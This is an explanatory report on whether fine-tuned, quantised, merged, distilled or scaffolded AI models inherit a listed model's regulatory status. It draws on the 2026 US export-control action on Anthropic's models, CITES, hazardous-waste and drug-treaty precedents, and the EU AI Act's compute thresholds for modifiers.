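# Whether fine-tuned, distilled or scaffolded AI systems inherit a listed model's status

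## What is a listed AI model, and what can be made from one?

A listed model is an AI model that a law, treaty annex or control list covers, by name or because it meets a stated criterion. Lawmakers have started to treat AI models the way export-control lists, chemical schedules and similar instruments treat other items. A company that wants to ship a machine tool abroad, for example, checks the list, and what it may do depends on whether the tool matches an entry. But a model is a file, and people who hold or use one routinely make other models and products from it. Inheritance of status is the rule, if there is one, that extends the listing to what they make.

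A 2026 case shows the difficulty. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff. The company could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Access to all its other models would continue, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

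The public record does not show whether the licence requirement would have applied to a customer's fine-tuned version of Fable 5, or to a small model that Anthropic had trained on Mythos 5's answers. The order was a company-specific letter, which Commerce normally keeps private, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out at the time that the government had not disclosed it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, of 26 June, which uses the term "Covered Models", but the quoted passages do not define it. The two model names were also less distinct than they look, since The Next Web (2026) described Fable 5 as the public-facing version of the same model as Mythos 5. The government relaxed the controls before anyone had needed to settle what else the listing covered,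 and Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that Fable 5 was back worldwide.

### Weights, training and the ways to alter a model

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed recipe for calculation, and a very large set of numbers that the recipe uses, called weights or parameters. The architecture and weights together determine what the model does, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

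Developers set the weights mainly through pre-training. The model works through an enormous body of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The usual measure of how much training a model has had is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations involved, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A good approximation is

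C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. The computer performs about two to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. For models that use only some of their weights on any given token, the formula includes only those weights.

Fine-tuning means further training an existing model's weights on additional data or tasks, such as medical questions or examples of polite refusal. It usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model. Developers tend to call very large amounts of extra training "continued pre-training", but there is no natural boundary between the two.

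Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, for example with four bits instead of sixteen. This makes the model smaller and cheaper to run, but usually slightly less accurate. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for tracing models' ancestry, gives file sizes of about 15 gigabytes for a model with seven billion parameters and 4.4 gigabytes for a common quantised version of one such model, Mistral-7B.

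Pruning removes weights that contribute little, one at a time or in whole blocks and layers. Developers often fine-tune the model afterward to recover lost performance.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, number by number, without training. In one common method the merged weights are W = B + Σ λᵢ(Wᵢ − B), where B is the weights of a base model, each Wᵢ is the weights of a fine-tune of it, and each λᵢ sets how much of that fine-tune's change is added. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that all the mainstream methods are linear or nearly linear, and that the merged models are usually fine-tunes of a shared base, with weights that are already almost parallel to each other.

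Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can have a different size and architecture and need not contain any of the teacher's weights. Bin Adil and Aamir note that examining weights therefore cannot detect distillation. Distilling a model requires only its outputs, which are often for sale.

Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or copies of itself. Because scaffolding doesn't change the model's weights, drafters can easily leave it out. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that controls AI development largely through training compute. Its definition of methods for creating frontier models includes training done after pre-training but excludes anything that leaves the parameters unchanged,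 such as prompting.

### Listing by name and listing by criterion

The June letter is an example of listing by name. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the European Commission designate an individual model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. The Act also lists by criterion, presuming that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities at that level, though the provider may argue otherwise. The Commission's guidelines add a lower, indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for a model to count as "general-purpose", provided that it can generate language, images or video.

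American controls have moved in the opposite direction, from setting a criterion to naming particular models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations under export control (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The Trump administration dropped that approach, and in its June 2026 action it named particular models without publishing any criteria. US controls could return to a criterion. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical parameters worry them, they could publish a control that applies to every developer's models.

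Listing a model by name is quick and leaves the developer in little doubt about which original model is meant, but a name is a poor guide to what else is covered. Mayer Brown describes the June letter as covering "Mythos and Fable models", while the passage that Axios quotes from the second letter concerns "the Claude Mythos 5 Model". A later Mythos model might be covered under the first wording but would not be under the second. Names are also easy to change. In June 2024, outsiders showed that a project called Llama3-V was substantially a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Bin Adil and Aamir, who describe this case, also report that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, held 2.9 million repositories by July 2026 and that, according to an earlier survey, more than 60% of its models had no documentation of which models they were derived from.

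A criterion does not depend on labels, but with a derived model it is unclear what to measure. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and a hobbyist uses 10^22 FLOP to adapt a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the hobbyist's total includes the original training, it comes to 3.0001 × 10^26 FLOP, and every trivial adaptation of a listed model is also a listed model. If only the new training counts, the total is one ten-thousandth of the threshold, although the adapted model may do everything the original does. A criterion based on capability avoids this problem, but a model's measured capability depends partly on the scaffolding around it during the test.

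No treaty list of AI models is in force as of December 2026. The closest candidate is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe describes as the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no annex of models. It also has not taken effect, which requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and then a wait of at least three months. On 23 October 2026, the register in the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member state. Even if four more had arrived the next day, the convention would not have taken effect until February 2027.

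Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. A treaty list would have to borrow its rule on inherited status from national law, EU law or older treaties on other subjects. National law offers limited help. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that three-quarters of the binding instruments in their sample do not define general-purpose AI.

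### Three questions and four tests

People arguing about derived models tend to conflate three questions: whether the derived model is the same item as the listed one, whether the same duties apply, and who bears those duties.

Two versions of the same model can carry different duties, as they did in June. The Next Web described Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as one model under two names. Yet from 26 June Anthropic could supply Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, without a licence to the organisations on an approved list, presumably because the two versions reached different people.

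Under EU guidance, a downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original provider who alters a general-purpose model, also becomes a provider if the alteration is large enough. The Commission sets the threshold at a third of the original training compute. The new provider's documentation has to cover only the changes and the new training data.

Who has the duty matters just as much under American law. Commerce addressed the June letter to Anthropic, and Mayer Brown explains that one of the two powers it relied on is a power to inform a particular person that they need a licence. An outsider with a fine-tuned Fable would not have received such a letter, so even a definite finding that the outsider's version was the same item would not have settled whether the outsider had any duty.

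Most of the dispute is about the first question, and there are four candidate tests for it:

- Descent of the weights: a model counts as the listed model if its weights came from the listed model's weights, through however many alterations (whether anyone can prove that is a separate problem).
- Capability: a model or product counts if it can do what the listed model can do, whatever its origin.
- Added training: a derived model goes on counting until someone has put more than a set amount of new training into it.
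- Presence as a component: a product counts if the listed model is running inside it.

A drafter can combine these tests, as several existing rules do, but they need different evidence. An inspector could apply the capability test with only access to the product, whereas the added-training test depends on records held by whoever did the training, who may prefer not to share them.

### Model L and seven cases

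It helps to try every rule on the same examples, starting with a hypothetical listed model called L. L has 10^12 parameters, and its developer trained it on 5 × 10^13 tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This is above all the thresholds mentioned so far, so L would be a natural candidate for either kind of listing.

| Case | What it is | New training compute | Relative to L's |
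|---|---|---|---|
| A | A quantised copy of L | None | – |
| B | An outsider's fine-tune of L | 10^22 FLOP | 1/30,000 |
| C | An outsider's continued training of L | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 40% |
| D | An 8-billion-parameter student, trained from scratch on 10^12 tokens written by L | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP | About 1/6,000 |
| E | The average of the weights of L and B | None beyond B's | – |
| F | An agent system that calls L unmodified | None | – |
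| G | An unlisted model whose scaffold lets it match L on tests | 5 × 10^24 FLOP, all on its own training | 1/60 |

L takes up two terabytes at sixteen bits per weight. If A uses four bits per weight, it takes up half a terabyte, and almost none of its stored numbers exactly equal L's.

B and C differ only in how much further training they received. By the formula above, B's budget allows about 1.7 billion tokens and C's allows 20 trillion, compared with the 50 trillion used to train L originally. The outsiders who make B and C need L's weights, or a service that trains them on request, and so does whoever makes E. E is the average of L and B, so it is L plus half of the change that fine-tuning made to produce B.

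D's compute is harder to measure than the others'. Training D took little compute, but L first had to generate the trillion tokens D was trained on. At two operations per parameter per token, that took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly forty times as much as training D. A compute rule has to specify whether D's total includes the compute used to generate the tokens. D is above the EU's 10^23 FLOP line if it does and below it if it doesn't.

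The maker of a scaffolded system may never possess the listed model. The system can be ordinary software that sends requests to the model developer's servers and acts on the replies, so the model and the product built around it may have different owners and be in different countries.

G has no connection with L. Its developer never used L's weights or trained on L's answers, and the model by itself is weaker than L. The scaffold brings it up to L's level by giving it tools and many attempts at each problem. This takes extra computation every time someone uses the system but adds nothing to the model's training compute.

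## How do existing control lists treat derivatives, mixtures and assemblies?

Lawmakers have already had to address inherited status for wildlife, industrial waste, drugs and exported goods. They have mostly used four devices: a limit on how far back a listed ancestor counts, a threshold amount of listed material below which controls don't apply, a requirement that officials be able to recognise the listed material, and a way to petition for release from control. All four were developed for physical goods, and some fit AI models better than others.

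### Wildlife: parts, derivatives and hybrids

The *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (CITES, 1973) is the closest precedent for a treaty list of AI models, because its member states maintain the lists by voting at regular conferences. Appendix I holds species threatened with extinction, and the treaty bans most commercial trade in them. Appendix II holds species that could become threatened if trade went unchecked. Appendix III holds species for which a single country has asked the others for help.

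CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, controls trade in "specimens". A specimen is any animal or plant of a listed species and, for animals in Appendices I and II, any "readily recognizable part or derivative". For plants in Appendix II and everything in Appendix III, only the parts and derivatives that the appendix specifies count, so the people who write those entries can decide, species by species, how far each one extends.

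The treaty does not define "readily recognizable". *Tension Points Within the Language of the CITES Treaty* (Favre, 1987) lists it among the vague phrases that had become a focus of disagreement between member states. The parties later agreed, in a CITES resolution on parts and derivatives, that a product counts as readily recognizable if a document, its packaging, a label or any other circumstance indicates that it comes from a listed species. They exempted coral sand because nobody can readily tell which species of coral it came from. Assembled goods also count, and the CITES training page *Specimen* gives a piano with ivory keys as an example of a derivative.

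Under the CITES resolution *Animal hybrids*, a hybrid with any Appendix I or II animal in its "recent lineage", generally the previous four generations, is treated as if it were a full member of the listed species. If the lineage includes animals from both appendices, the stricter Appendix I applies. The stated reason is to support the controls on the listed species, presumably because a dealer could otherwise pass off a purebred animal as a cross. For example, if one of a cat's sixteen great-great-grandparents was a serval, an Appendix II species, and the rest were house cats, CITES still covers the cat but not its kittens by a house cat.

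Another paper called *Animal hybrids* (2000), by the CITES secretariat, describes where the number four came from. The parties adopted the resolution in 1997 without defining the phrase. One delegation said that it should mean four generations, and nobody objected. A committee endorsed that reading the next year, the secretariat circulated it, and no country reported a problem. The secretariat then proposed writing it into the resolution, without giving a biological argument for four rather than three or six. The procedure is the useful part for a treaty on AI, because the parties settled a technical cut-off, and can change it, without amending CITES itself.

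Read literally, the resolution could also cover every later generation, because if a hybrid counts as a full member of the listed species, its offspring have a listed parent. The American regulation, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces, avoids this by counting only *purebred* listed animals in the previous four generations. A list of AI models would need a similar word to make clear whether to count back to L itself or to the latest model that inherited L's status.

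Counting generations would work badly for AI. In breeding, each cross with an unlisted animal takes months or years and halves the share of listed ancestry, but fine-tuning involves no such halving. If someone fine-tunes L five times in a row, using case B's 10^22 FLOP each time, the result is five generations from L and outside a four-generation limit. The new training totals only 5 × 10^22 FLOP, one six-thousandth of L's own, and an evader could make each step far smaller. Merging is more like breeding, since averaging L with an unlisted model gives each half the weight, and four such rounds leave L with a sixteenth. But merged models usually share a base, so the "unlisted" partner would often already be related to L.

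The rule on labels would cover a model whose maker advertises its ancestry, but would do little about makers who omit it, as most on Hugging Face already do. The parties exempted coral sand because they could not determine its origin, and a similar exemption for AI would exclude many distilled models like D from control.

### Hazardous waste: mixtures and residues

Under the US Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA), a waste is hazardous if it is ignitable, corrosive, reactive or toxic. It is also hazardous if it matches a description on a list that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps, such as certain sludges from electroplating. EPA's *RCRA Hazardous Waste Delisting* (2002) explains that a waste matching a listed description is hazardous regardless of its particular chemical composition.

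Two rules extend the list. Under the mixture rule, mixing a listed waste with any other solid waste makes the whole mixture hazardous. Under the derived-from rule, any waste produced by treating, storing or disposing of a listed waste is also hazardous, including sludge, ash and the liquid that seeps from a landfill. EPA's *Hazardous Waste Identification Rule (HWIR)* (2001) gives preventing evasion as a main reason for the rules. Without them, a company could mix a listed waste with something else, or process it slightly, and claim that the result no longer matched the listed description.

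Several industry commenters told EPA that a material is either hazardous or not when measured against a standard, and that its origin is irrelevant. Similar reasoning supports a capability test for AI. Of the 38 commenters who addressed whether the rules were necessary, 26 opposed keeping them. EPA answered that processing often moves a hazard instead of removing it. For example, a plant that cleans wastewater can leave the heavy metals in its sludge.

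EPA issued the rules in 1980. The federal appeals court in Washington struck them down in December 1991, in *Shell Oil Co. v. E.P.A*, because the agency had not given the public adequate notice and opportunity to comment. The court did not decide whether EPA had the power to make such rules, and it later confirmed in *Mobil Oil Corp. v. U.S. E.P.A* that it had left that question open. It did call the derived-from rule "counterintuitive" for processes designed to make waste harmless, since the rule presumes that they fail. EPA reinstated both rules temporarily in March 1992. Congress then stopped the agency from letting them lapse, and EPA made them permanent in 2001.

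Industry sued again and lost, in the D.C. Circuit's *American Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2003). EPA had conceded that some mixtures and derivatives pose no hazard. The court still found it reasonable for EPA to presume that all of them do until someone shows otherwise, because many do and EPA could not analyse in advance every mixture a company might create. The decision relied on a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An American agency that wanted a similar presumption for AI models should therefore seek explicit authority from Congress.

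The hazardous waste rules set no general concentration below which a mixture is exempt, only specific exceptions. The eCFR's *Definition of hazardous waste* exempts certain wastewater mixtures that contain no more than 1 part per million of solvents such as benzene, or 25 parts per million of others such as toluene. Used oil that contains more than 1,000 parts per million of halogens (chlorine and related elements) is presumed to have been mixed with listed waste unless the owner proves otherwise. An inspector can therefore infer mixing from a measurement without having seen it happen. A law on AI could similarly presume that a model derives from a listed one if their weights are similar.

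A facility can petition to have its waste excluded from the list, a process called "delisting". The eCFR's *Petitions to amend part 261 to exclude a waste* requires the petitioner to show that the waste no longer meets the criteria that put it on the list, using at least four samples taken over a representative period. EPA must also consider other reasons why the waste might be dangerous. A successful petition covers only that facility's waste.

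Few delisting petitions succeeded. From 1980 to 1999, EPA reviewed more than 900, delisted 136 waste streams and denied 108 petitions. Most of the other petitions were withdrawn or became moot. The programme cost $107 million to $226 million, or roughly $0.8 million to $1.7 million per delisted stream, and petitioners paid most of it. EPA estimated that the delistings saved $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion net. But in a 1990 review, the agency itself had called the process "slow, onerous, ineffective, and at times controversial", which industry quoted to the D.C. Circuit in 2003.

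The presumption is appealing for AI because the person who altered a model usually knows more about the alteration than any regulator does. A company that has pruned L down to a small program for sorting customer emails could petition to have it released from control. But a system that handled about 45 petitions a year would not cope with the number of fine-tunes people publish, so it would need automatic exemptions for common harmless cases. Proof is also harder for AI, because a model that fails a test of an ability may still have it, or may regain it with a little more training, whereas four samples can show how much cadmium is in a sludge.

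### Drugs: salts, isomers and preparations

The schedules of the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 and the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 list substances by name and also cover their salts. Ordinary cocaine powder is a salt, cocaine hydrochloride, and simple chemistry converts it to the base form and back, so a list that left out salts would be nearly useless. Schedule I of the 1961 treaty also covers isomers (molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement), esters and ethers, apart from named exceptions. One is dextromethorphan, a common cough medicine that is the mirror image of a listed opioid.

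Mixtures that contain a listed drug are called "preparations", and by default they carry much the same controls as the drug they contain. If a preparation contains several psychotropic substances, the 1971 treaty applies the controls for the most strictly controlled one. The 1961 treaty relaxes the controls for certain weak preparations. Codeine preparations qualify if they combine the drug with other ingredients and contain no more than 100 milligrams of it per dose, or 2.5% in an undivided preparation. Cocaine preparations qualify only if they contain 0.1% cocaine or less and nobody could readily recover a dangerous amount of it from them.

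The 1971 treaty lets a country exempt any preparation from some controls if the preparation presents little or no risk of abuse and people cannot extract an abusable quantity of the drug by readily applicable means. The country must notify the United Nations, and the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs can end the exemption if the World Health Organization later advises against it.

Case A, the quantised copy of L, is very like a salt. It is the same thing in another form, so a list should cover it without further argument. Recoverability is a promising test for products built on a listed model. An application that uses L to translate menus, and gives users no other way to reach it, resembles a weak codeine tablet, but an agent system that passes any request on to L does not. The test would be hard to pass for anyone who hands over weights, because the recipient can take the model out of the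 product and retrain it.

Neither drug treaty automatically covers a new molecule that merely acts like a listed drug. Someone has to propose each substance, and the Commission has to vote on it. Chemists have exploited the resulting delay for years by making variants of fentanyl. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids some of this delay by listing families of chemicals by their structure.

### Export controls: American parts and American tools

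The US Export Administration Regulations extend to some goods that foreign companies make abroad. One basis is content. If a foreign product contains American parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination, the exporter calculates

share = value of the controlled American content ÷ value of the whole product.

Under the *de minimis* rule, US export regulations generally do not cover a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up 25% or less of its value, or 10% or less for embargoed destinations such as Iran. A $10,000 machine containing $2,000 of controlled American chips is therefore covered if it is shipped to Iran, but not if it is shipped to most other countries. The rule spares foreign manufacturers from seeking American permission over a minor component. Some sensitive items have no minimum, so any amount brings the product under the regulations. A manufacturer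 whose product is covered can redesign it with less controlled American content, and otherwise has to apply for a licence or use an exception.

A percentage of value is a poor measure for AI. A model that its developer gives away has a market price of zero, so any product built on it would fall below the threshold. If the developer charges for the model, the seller of a derived product could cut the model's share of the value from 50% to 5% by adding expensive, unrelated features, and the product would be just as dangerous.

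The other basis for control is how an item was made. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item can fall under American control because its maker used certain American technology or software, even if the item contains nothing American. In 2020, the Commerce Department used a version of this rule to stop foreign factories that relied on American tools from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. The rule exists because a factory's output can matter more than any part the United States ships to it.

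The foreign direct product rule covers only a short chain of products. A "direct product" is the immediate product of using the technology, although the rule can also cover goods made by a plant that is itself a direct product. The versions in force typically also require the item to fit a technical description and to be going to particular countries or companies.

Of the rules in these four regimes, the foreign direct product rule, which Commerce adapted for model weights in 2025, comes closest to covering distillation. A distilled model contains nothing of the listed model, but its developer used the listed model to make it. The word "direct" is a problem because the immediate product of running the listed model is text, and the distilled model is the product of training on that text. To cover distilled models, a drafter would have to include them explicitly and add a technical description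 of which ones count. Otherwise, every spam filter trained on a few of the listed model's answers would be listed too.

### Free copies and stronger descendants

Limits on concentration and dose make sense because a small amount of a dangerous substance usually does little harm. There is no equivalent small amount of L. The quantised copy in case A does nearly everything L does and can be copied a thousand times for the price of the storage. Mistakes are also harder to reverse. EPA can probably still find a wrongly delisted sludge in a landfill, but if a regulator wrongly delists a model and its developer publishes the weights, relisting the model will not recover the copies.

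One part of the regulator's job is easier for models than for waste, because a single set of tests covers every exact copy of a model, however many are made. Waste varies from batch to batch, so petitioners have to sample it over time.

A derived model may also be more capable than its source, so a rule that stops covering descendants once they differ enough can exempt the more capable ones. Case C has 40% more training than L and is more likely than B to outperform it, yet a limit on added training would exempt C rather than B. Heroin is an ester of morphine and considerably more potent, and the 1961 treaty lists it separately instead of having it inherit morphine's status. The treaty also places heroin, but not morphine, on Schedule IV, which recommends stricter measures. An AI list could likewise give C its own entry, but only if someone tests C again after the extra training.

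No rule based on descent covers G, the unlisted model with a powerful scaffold. Waste law would cover the equivalent case through its tests for four hazardous characteristics, since a waste that catches fire easily is hazardous whatever its source. EPA kept the derived-from rule alongside those tests, telling companies that wanted to rely on the tests alone that a residue can be dangerous in ways they miss. The case for tracing an AI model's descent is likewise strongest when tests are poor at detecting what the model can do.

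## When does EU law treat a modified model as a new one?

Whether EU law treats a modified model as new depends mainly on who modified it. The European Commission will treat every version of a model as the same model if the original developer does the retraining, no matter how often. Anyone else who modifies the model normally becomes responsible for a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used in the original training.

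Neither rule is in the AI Act itself. Three of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles, touch on the subject, but none specifies when a modified model becomes a new one. According to recital 97, people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". Under recital 109, someone who does so should have duties only for the modification. Under recital 111, training compute includes the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that a model produced).

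The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill that gap. The Commission published them on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

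A model can have two kinds of status under the Act. The provider of a general-purpose model, which usually means one trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model also has systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. L was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty times the higher threshold.

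### Later versions by the same developer

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities. Anything the developer then does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. The Commission's stated reason is that developers distil, quantise and merge their models as they go, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

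The result would therefore still be L if L's own developer did the quantising in case A, the fine-tuning in B or even the long continued training in C. The developer could not shed L's status by renaming the new version. It would also have to keep assessing L's risks throughout the model's life, with fuller assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

The rule is less clear about D, the small student. The Commission mentions distillation as one way a provider develops "a model", which suggests that a student made by L's developer counts as the same model as L. But D's weights start from scratch, and training them on a trillion tokens could reasonably count as a separate large pre-training run. Depending on the reading, D is either classed as having systemic risk because of its teacher or treated as a small model with no special status.

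In its FAQ, the European Commission says it did not try to separate major updates from minor ones because it could not yet define a good boundary and wanted to give companies legal certainty. It also warns that a release marketed as a new model may not legally be one, and that telling the difference may require unpublished details of the training.

Later versions can inherit privileges as well as duties. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission accepts that this grace period may cover a version released now. A company whose original model met the 2025 cutoff could release a much stronger version under a new name in late 2026 and still have months before the duties applied.

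### Modifications by an outsider

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission took this idea from its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, under which an overhauled product may count as new. It then added an indicative criterion that is easier to check, which is met if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

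With the usual formula for training compute, the comparison is

modification ÷ original ≈ (6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens.

The number of parameters cancels, so a modifier who does ordinary retraining becomes a provider if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For L, that threshold is about 17 trillion tokens, or 10^26 FLOP. B's maker used 1.7 billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of the threshold, so it does not become a provider. C's maker used 20 trillion tokens, so it becomes a provider.

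The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed limit would therefore let people who modify large models train on less new data. As a side effect, the more compute a developer used to train a model, the more an outsider can use to modify it without becoming responsible for the result.

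The Commission chose a third because it expects that much training to change the model significantly and to involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission also expects the risks to change in ways that the original developer could not have foreseen. It cites no experiments showing that these effects begin at a third rather than at a tenth or a half. It admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold, and describes the criterion as "primarily forward-looking".

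Once C's maker is a provider, its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. But because L has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that C does too. C's maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and then take on all the duties for models with systemic risk. An earlier draft of the guidelines included a sentence requiring the modifier to assess the whole modified model afresh. The final version omits it, although it is hard to see how anyone could assess the risks of C's extra training separately from the rest of C.

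C's maker can contest the presumption by arguing that C does not match the most advanced models. The Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so descendants of an ageing model may be able to leave the category as newer models overtake them. It will not accept safeguards as a reason, because it considers a highly capable model with good filters to still have systemic risk, which the filters only help manage. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides, as an applicant's do in the delisting of hazardous waste. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments and the facts later change substantially, the provider has to notify it again.

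#### When the modifier does not know the original's compute

Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise.

A company that knows L's training compute can use up to 10^26 FLOP to modify L before becoming a provider, while one that doesn't can use only 3.3 × 10^24, a thirtieth as much. Two companies could each retrain L with 10^25 FLOP and produce identical models, yet only the one that didn't know L's compute would have to notify the Commission and assess systemic risk. L's developer could relieve that company of those duties by publishing the compute figure. The gap also widens as models' training compute grows,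 because the 3.3 × 10^24 threshold stays the same until the law's 10^25 figure is changed.

A cautious default can be justified, because modifiers would otherwise have a reason to avoid finding out the figure. But the Commission should already have that figure for a model with systemic risk, so it could tell modifiers whether they exceed the threshold.

Even informed modifiers may be unsure whether they have crossed the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%. C's true figure is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so an estimate of 9.5 × 10^25 would be within that margin but below the threshold. L's developer is allowed the same margin for its own figure.

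#### Whether a small modification can ever be enough

The Commission's documents are inconsistent on whether someone who modifies a model using little compute can become a provider. The guidelines treat compute as only an indication of whether a change is significant, so someone who used very little could still count as a provider if, for example, they removed a model's safety training and so increased its systemic risk. In a separate Q&A, however, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. It says this lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden.

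B would not count as a new model under the stricter wording, whatever the fine-tune does, but under the guidelines' wording it still could if the Commission found the change in risk significant. The difference matters because experiments have shown that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals.

It may also be unclear who modified the model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. So if L's developer keeps the fine-tuned weights on its servers, a customer's version may count as the developer's own work, and therefore as L.

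### What counts as training compute

The European Commission counts compute in two ways. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, it counts only the compute that directly updated the model's weights. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, it uses a cumulative total that generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Compute used for failed experiments and safety testing does not count.

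Anyone who merges models, or starts training from existing weights, has to include the compute that produced those weights in the cumulative total. The total is therefore just over 3 × 10^26 FLOP for both B and E, the average of L and B, which is far above the 10^25 threshold. The makers of B and E avoid the duties for systemic risk only because neither has done enough to become a provider. In effect, the modified weights keep L's status, but the modifier takes on none of the duties attached to it.

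The Commission's guidelines explain how to count merged weights towards a model's cumulative compute, but not whether to count them towards the size of a modification. Suppose an outsider averages L with C. Averaging involves no training, so the modification itself uses almost no compute. But if the extra 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP behind C's weights counts, the modification exceeds the one-third threshold.

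The Commission treats distillation differently. The compute that trained the teacher does not count towards the student's total, but the compute the teacher used to write the student's training data does, unless that data is public. The Commission makes this exception because developers may be unable to tell such data apart from everything else on the internet.

D's two totals are:

- Weight updates: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about half of the 10^23 line for general-purpose models.
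- Cumulative compute: 4.8 × 10^22 + 2 × 10^24 ≈ 2.05 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the 10^25 line for systemic risk.

D is below both thresholds, and neither total includes L's own 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Classifying D as a modification of L would not change the outcome, because each total is less than 1% of L's compute.

The Commission can still bring D under the rules in other ways. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it is competent at a wide range of tasks, and a student trained on a frontier model's answers could plausibly qualify. If D matched the most advanced models, the Commission could also designate it as having systemic risk. Both routes depend on what D can do, so someone would have to test it first.

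The European Commission's FAQ adds some confusion by describing the 10^23 threshold in terms of cumulative compute. On that wording, D would be twenty times over it. The guidelines define the two totals explicitly and are presumably the better source.

The rule on synthetic data also requires a developer to count the compute used to generate text that it later discarded. Suppose D's maker had L write five trillion tokens and kept the best trillion. Generating them all would take 10^25 FLOP, which would put D's cumulative total just over the threshold for systemic risk, even though the compute for its weight updates would still be too low for D to be presumed general-purpose. Publishing all five trillion tokens would bring the total back down to 4.8 × 10^22 and reduce the maker's duties, but it would also give everyone else free material for distilling L.

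### The draft with fixed thresholds

The European Commission's earlier *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025) took a different approach, proposing fixed compute thresholds for modifications. Under that proposal, a model that could generate text or images would have been presumed general-purpose above 10^22 FLOP. A modifier would have become a provider with ordinary duties by using a third of that amount, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier would have taken on the heavier duties at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

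| Case | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| B: fine-tune with 10^22 FLOP | Maker is a provider with ordinary duties | Maker is not a provider |
| C: continued training with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Maker is a provider with systemic-risk duties | Same |
| D: student with 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP of weight updates | Presumed general-purpose | Below the general-purpose line |

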